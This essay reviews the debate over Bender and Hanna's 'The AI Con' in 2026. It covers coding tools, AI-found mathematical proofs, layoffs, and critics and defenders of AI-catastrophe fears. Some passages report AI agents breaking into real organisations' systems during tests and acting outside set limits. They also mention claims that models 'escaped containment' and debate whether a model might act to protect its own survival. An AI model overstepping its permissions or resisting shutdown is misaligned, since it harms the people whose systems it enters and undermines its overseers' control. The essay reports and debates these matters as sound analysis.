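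Programmers who wrote about their own work that year also doubted the bigger numbers. O'Bryant (2026), in *2x, not 10x*, calls the tools life-changing and estimates "maybe even a 2x improvement". He uses them for rough drafts, which he revises heavily because he doesn't trust the tools to judge whether code will be easy to maintain. Alex Ewerlöf, an engineer who builds products with language models, is harsher. *Coding is NOT solved* (Ewerlöf, 2026) says that anyone who thinks the models write decent code doesn't understand code, though it grants that creating software has become much cheaper.

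In *The LLM Critics Are Right. I Use LLMs Anyway*, Theocharis (2026) describes a developers' conference in Berlin where the audience loudly applauded criticism of language models while some of them had an AI coding tool open on their laptops. Theocharis, the chief technology officer of a software company, admits to the same inconsistency.

None of the three was writing about *The AI Con*, and three blog posts are a small sample. But all of them are sceptical of the hype and use the tools anyway, so disproving the "20x" claim doesn't disprove the retort. O'Bryant also explains that programming suits these models because a model can write a button, click it, see whether it works and try again. It matters much less whether the model understood anything when a computer can check the result.

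### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can check results too. In July 2025, Gleick listed proofs of unsolved theorems among the industry's grandiose forecasts. Bender and Hanna were just as doubtful about science in general, writing, "We're told that AI is on the verge of doing science for us." The science writer Horgan (2026) quotes the passage with approval in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*. He had just heard Bender speak at the institute where he teaches.

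Within months, AI had done some of it. By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map passes a certain test at every point, another polynomial map can reverse it. Terence Tao (July 2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the example is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximation methods is intractable. Scott Aaronson (October 2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

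Before the October proof, Bender and Hanna had answered OpenAI's earlier results by asking who deserved the credit. Bender and Hanna (2026), in *Working 9 to Hype*, discussed a Scientific American article about ten solutions OpenAI had announced. Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, accused the company of running "roughshod" over earlier work and said this pointed to research misconduct. In Bender's summary of the charge, OpenAI had said that nobody was making progress on the problems, while its solutions combined recent papers without citing them. A month later, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) took on long posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg about superhuman AI. Its closing segment included a statement by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, which the hosts described as being about OpenAI "trying to take credit for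 his work". The show notes also link to Bender's debate with Bubeck.

The complaints about credit are serious, but they don't make the proofs wrong. If the ten solutions joined recent papers together, they still solved open problems, and OpenAI should have cited the papers. If Moshkovitz is right about the construction, "recombination" is a poor description of the October proof. These results also weaken Bender's argument in the debate about hidden training data, because the data can't have contained the proof of a conjecture that nobody had proved, though it may have contained useful pieces.

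Bubeck was right that breakthroughs might come but less right about their acceptance, because OpenAI also supplied a version of its proof for Lean, a program that checks every step whether or not a human understands the whole proof.

Bender can still hold her view of meaning. Lean itself works only on the form of a proof, so she can consistently say that the model arranged symbols without knowing what they were about. But then no one can infer from a lack of meaning what such a program will be unable to do, and the book relies on that inference. The proofs don't settle whether a model is conscious or who will benefit from it.

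### Jobs

Raju also disputes the book's slogan that AI will make jobs worse instead of replacing them. He expects AI to threaten some programmers' jobs in the medium term. He compares Bengaluru, a centre of the software industry, with Mumbai and Ahmedabad, where the textile mills closed about forty years ago. The closures suddenly made relatively well-off workers poor, which he says fed communal politics.

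In their August 2026 episode, Bender and Hanna discussed Block, a payments company that had laid off about 4,000 people, or 40 per cent of its staff. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, then co-wrote an essay about rebuilding the company around AI. Bender said that companies make such cuts to lift their share price. They claim that AI can do the work, she said, but "it's never true". Their other example, Meta, supports their argument better, because people there could lose their jobs because of AI even if it did none of their work. Meta was planning to spend at least $125 billion that year, largely on AI, and according to an internal memo, cutting about 10 per cent of staff would help to offset the company's other investments.

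The evidence is mixed, so "never" is still too strong. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in a study whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", found that American employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. The Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, reported that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

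So the slogan may be true for most people who already have a job but wrong for some who are looking for their first. Other troubles in the same occupations could explain part of the gap, such as the technology industry cutting back after its hiring during the pandemic. Employment figures also can't be used to judge how good the software is, because a company that stops hiring beginners leaves the same gap whether AI does their work well, does it badly or leaves it to the older staff.

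## The dispute with readers who fear an AI catastrophe

Bender and Hanna doubt warnings about AI as much as promises about it. Chapter six of *The AI Con* argues that fear of an AI catastrophe is another kind of hype. The chapter takes its title from a line by HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Readers who take seriously the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction, have reason to complain that the chapter misdescribes their beliefs.

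### Guesses in brackets

The argument begins on the book's opening pages, with Schumer's Senate forum. The guests' estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. Bender and Hanna object that the notation makes a guess look like a statistic, and that the estimates come from "fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They are right that nobody has measured this probability, and a range that wide mostly shows that the guests did not know it. But the guests' uncertainty does not show that the risk is negligible. A government that ignores the risk is implicitly assuming that its probability is close to zero.

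Bender and Hanna then list harms that have already happened. Besides the wrongful arrests in Detroit, they describe apps that let teenagers make fake nude pictures of their classmates, and a system called the Gospel that helped the Israeli military expand its list of targets in Gaza. They call talk of p(doom) a "ruse" that keeps people in awe of the technology and too distracted to notice such harms. They made much the same argument in Scientific American in 2023, after the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement about the risk of extinction.

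In chapter six, Bender and Hanna add that "doomers", who expect catastrophe from AI, and "boosters", who expect great benefits, are "two sides of the same coin" (page 138). They say both groups believe that AI is inevitable, that it will be autonomous and powerful, and that it will do good in the end "if we play our cards right". The technology journalist Wendy Grossman accepts this argument in her review. She writes that one side frightens people with made-up scenarios while the other complains about regulation, and that both ignore present harms. On page 156, Bender and Hanna call the evidence for the doomers' scenarios thin, "we'd say even nonexistent".

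The image of the coin fits a company head who warns about AI while building it, but not people who want the building to stop. Leigh Phillips reports in Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI. Someone who thought such AI was inevitable, or would be beneficial if handled well, would not propose a permanent ban.

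### A blogger's reply

Few safety-minded readers seem to have answered the book at length. The fullest reply is *"The AI Con" Con*, by a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. It dates from early 2026, since it quotes an exchange between Bender and the journalist Robert Wright, whose interview *The Case Against AI* (Wright, Hanna and Bender, 2026) is dated 20 January. Another site had copied part of the post by 5 March. The blogger is a committed longtermist, meaning he thinks improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Many people who worry about AI are not longtermists, so his post can't represent them all.

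He begins with the chapter's summary of the feared scenario, in which machines become "sentient" enough to have interests of their own. He objects that a system that makes plans and carries them out can be dangerous without being conscious. He is right, and Bender has since supplied a supporting example of things that are dangerous without having a mind. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, a podcast episode from May 2026, Bender and Hanna (2026) watched a video of a panel that Sanders had hosted on the existential threat of AI. One panellist, the physicist Max Tegmark, argued that humans keep other animals in zoos because humans are smarter. Bender replied that plenty of viruses and bacteria can "take us out".

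The socialist writer Richard Seymour makes a more careful version of the chapter's objection in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He argues that a language model has no more goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers may find it useful to describe its regular behaviour as a goal, but they are wrong to treat that description as a cause that can produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off. But software can produce further goals without wanting anything. A chess program protects its queen because positions without one usually lose, even if nobody gave it a separate goal of keeping the queen. Experiments are needed to find out whether a language model would protect its own survival in this way, since its lack of an inner life doesn't settle the question.

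Bender and Hanna reject alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because, they write, it assumes that "AI development is inevitable". Bentham's Bulldog replies that a country can prepare for biological weapons without thinking that anyone is bound to build them. He is right about the logic, but Bender and Hanna's criticism works better against companies, which do use inevitability as an excuse. As Seymour describes it, the excuse is that if conscientious people don't build the technology, worse people will.

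Bender and Hanna give four further reasons, and Bentham's Bulldog answers each:

- They say that what companies now develop as AI does not work and does not help most people on earth. He replies that most people don't use rockets either. The Philosophical Salon has a reviewer who found the attack on catastrophism persuasive but also objected to "does not work", as a claim that carries too much of the book's weight.
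- They say that AI has no precise definition. He replies that "explosion" is hard to define too, and things still explode. That is enough to show that an ill-defined technology can arrive, though it does make forecasts of *when* it will arrive less meaningful.
- They say that no solid evidence puts AI research on a path to its undefined destination. He points to new mathematical proofs, and the results of 2026 have made that answer stronger.
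- They say that mass automation is undesirable. He replies that something can be undesirable and still be inevitable, and also that AI might help cure cancer. His first point is sound, but it doesn't touch their view that people should refuse the technology.

He responds less well to their demand for extraordinary evidence. He asks what is so extraordinary about the claim that very capable AI "could pose serious threats", given how much money companies stand to make by building it. That claim is modest, but Bender and Hanna are mainly disputing the claim that AI may kill everyone. For that to happen, the system would also have to pursue something harmful, gain enough power to do it, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it. He also says that nobody should glibly dismiss two winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Their award is a good reason to read their arguments,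 but not a substitute for those arguments.

### Eugenics and the far future

The chapter traces longtermism to the "Anglo-American eugenics movement". According to Bentham's Bulldog, its only evidence is that Julian Huxley, who coined the word "transhumanism", was a eugenicist. He replies that if a eugenicist had invented the word "con", this would not discredit Bender and Hanna's book. An idea's origin does not refute it, so he is right on this narrow point. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres give a fuller version of the history in a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, a set of movements that runs from transhumanism to longtermism. Such a history could count against longtermism if it showed that longtermists still rank some people's lives above others, but Bender and Hanna would have to find that ranking in longtermists' current arguments.

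Bender and Hanna also say that one of the main arguments for longtermism is that people should discount suffering today for the sake of trillions of future humans in space. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this would be a conclusion of longtermism, not an argument for it, and that a longtermist need not see anything good in creating extra happy people. He argues instead that the future will contain many people, that they matter, and that we can affect how well they live. He concludes from this that the effects of our actions on the far future matter "far more than their near-term impacts". He therefore corrects Bender and Hanna's account of the reasoning but confirms that it leads to the ranking they dislike.

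He complains that they never say which step they reject. The last step is the one they could most easily reject, since people have a poor record of predicting the effects of their actions a century ahead, let alone a million years.

The fear of AI doesn't depend on any of this. If AI had even a 1 per cent chance of killing the eight billion people now alive, that would amount to

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000{,}000{,}000 = 80{,}000{,}000$$

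expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. A person can doubt the 1 per cent, but doesn't need a theory about the far future to care about it. Bentham's Bulldog makes the point in passing when he says that extinction would be bad for people in poor countries too.

Bender and Hanna write that "actually existing human suffering" goes ignored while people worry about rogue algorithms. He answers that effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time, fund charities that save about 50,000 lives a year, mostly in poor countries. The figure is hard to confirm because it is an estimate of deaths that didn't happen. At about $5,000 per life, a common estimate for the most effective health charities, saving that many people would cost $250 million a year, which is plausible for a movement with several very rich donors. Even if the charities save far fewer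 people, the claim that this suffering is ignored would still be wrong.

But it would not answer the complaint about AI, because a mosquito net does not help a man whom the police arrest over a bad face match. Bender and Hanna ask whose problems reach a Senate forum, and who looks important once they do. They suspect that p(doom) appeals to powerful people because it casts them as heroes, and that companies benefit when their products seem almost godlike. Half of the chapter is an argument about power, which Bentham's Bulldog never addresses. His post treats the chapter as a bad argument about what AI will do.

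### Whether the warnings are advertising

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that the companies were "gambling with our lives", that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." MPR News published the Associated Press report the next day as *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and stayed there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent.

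Seymour accepts that both men mean what they say. Bender and Hanna's theory allows for that, since they write that some sellers "seem to believe their own marketing" and that what matters is whether it sells. So Coxon's sincerity doesn't refute the theory, which has to be judged by the effects of the warnings.

Some of what followed supports it. The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. Anthropic has little to fear from such a resignation if its chief executive can largely agree with it and carry on. Seymour adds that years of similar warnings haven't hurt business, and that a machine powerful enough to destroy the world sounds worth investing in.

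Other effects are harder to explain as sales. Futrelle (2026) writes in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that Coxon's thread prompted new demands for action in Washington. Benton (2026) explains in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had left two weeks earlier to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. He thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

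A month later, Yoshua Bengio, one of the two Turing Award winners and a guest at Schumer's forum, went further. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asked researchers he had trained to leave the companies building the most advanced models. If many did, the companies would lose some of the staff they most need. Bengio also wrote that he had once played down his colleagues' worries because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm, an example of how self-interest can also lead researchers to deny a danger.

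Gebru, DAIR's founder, told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that OpenAI and Anthropic were amplifying talk of doom because they were about to sell shares and wanted defence contracts. She then said they were using the same talk as an excuse not to sell shares. If the warnings serve the companies either way, no outcome could count against her explanation.

It makes more sense to judge the warnings by who gives them. When chief executives warn about their own products, Bender and Hanna have good reason to suspect advertising. But Coxon and Bengio were telling people to distrust the companies, and the book's account of doomers hardly allows for warnings like theirs.

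### The authors' answer

Bender and Hanna did not change their minds. Nine days after Coxon resigned, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) published *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, a reading list for anxious friends and relatives. They describe a subculture that "fervently believes" it is building a machine god, possibly an evil one, and that has got worked up over "yet another 'whistleblower'". They don't name Coxon or discuss what he said. The list starts with Bender and Hanna's own book and repeats its sentence from page 156 about nonexistent evidence.

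Futrelle recounts that by then AI agents from several companies had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These incidents come nowhere near proving that AI will kill everyone, but they show systems acting outside the limits people had set. That is part of what safety-minded readers fear, so "nonexistent" is no longer fair. The reading list responds by recommending an article by Eryk Salvaggio that disputes the idea that OpenAI's models "escaped containment".

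The list also recommends an August episode of the podcast called *Rumors of a Singularity Have Been Grossly Exaggerated*. The singularity is a supposed point at which AI improves itself faster than people can follow. According to the list, soon after OpenAI announced that its products had caused a "cyber incident", Sam Altman claimed that the singularity had already begun. If so, this is a better example of doom as advertising than anything Coxon did, because the head of a company was using its accident as a reason to boast.

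The fullest argument is in the episode on Sanders's panel. Nathalie Maréchal, the guest, pointed out that nobody discussing nuclear weapons imagines that the bombs make decisions. She thought the panellists "put the agency and the risk squarely on AI itself" and excused the people who build and profit from it. Hanna added that what matters is which critical systems people connect the software to. Her point is useful whether or not the software ever becomes very intelligent.

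But Maréchal was unfair to Sanders. In the first clip the hosts played, he said that "the richest, most powerful people in the world" were building a runaway train with no brakes, which blames the builders. Bender conceded that another panellist, David Krueger, sounded as if he was holding companies to account, and guessed that this was how such people had won Sanders over.

Bender also objected to an AI treaty modeled on nuclear arms control, because governments would be making promises about what private companies do. Governments made such promises in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, when they agreed to phase out ozone-damaging chemicals that private companies produced.

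The same episode contains some evidence about whether fear of catastrophe distracts from other harms. When Sanders complained that the Senate had held no serious discussions of the threat, Bender replied that one of Schumer's nine forums had dealt with nothing else, which leaves eight on other subjects. Maréchal said she had been impressed by a press conference a few weeks earlier where Sanders and union leaders talked about AI and labour. Sanders, at least, was still addressing the harms that Bender and Hanna care about. But Maréchal also said that effective altruists were putting large sums into congressional primaries, fellowships and think tanks. Such spending can shift attention in ways that one senator's activities wouldn't show.

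That September, other journalists shared the authors' suspicion. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argued that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and redemption distracts people from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the industry had imposed. Phillips, writing in the same socialist magazine as Seymour, disagreed. He granted that earlier panics, from the millennium bug to "grey goo", had come to nothing, but reminded readers that the wolf does finally come in the story of the boy who cried wolf.

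### Distrust in common

Both camps think that AI companies can't be left to regulate themselves. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, delivered on 23 September, Bengio said that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". Bender and Hanna would dispute the catastrophic risks, but they want companies to prove that their products are not harmful, a rule that would also suit Bengio.

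In October, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the other Turing Award winner, joined 400 scientists who called for an international AI regulator. Their open letter also asks for AI breaches to be made public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). Bender and Hanna have long asked for more transparency, and people whose data an AI agent has stolen need to know about it however likely extinction is. Phillips wants to use unions and government regulation together to influence the industry, which is close to what Hanna has said about union contracts.

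The two sides are still not allies. Maréchal warned on the podcast that progressives who team up with effective altruists are falling for the fallacy that "the enemy of my enemy is my friend". In its show notes in November 2026, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 complained that leading Democrats had responded to the elections by growing closer to the technology industry and to "'AI safety' grifters".
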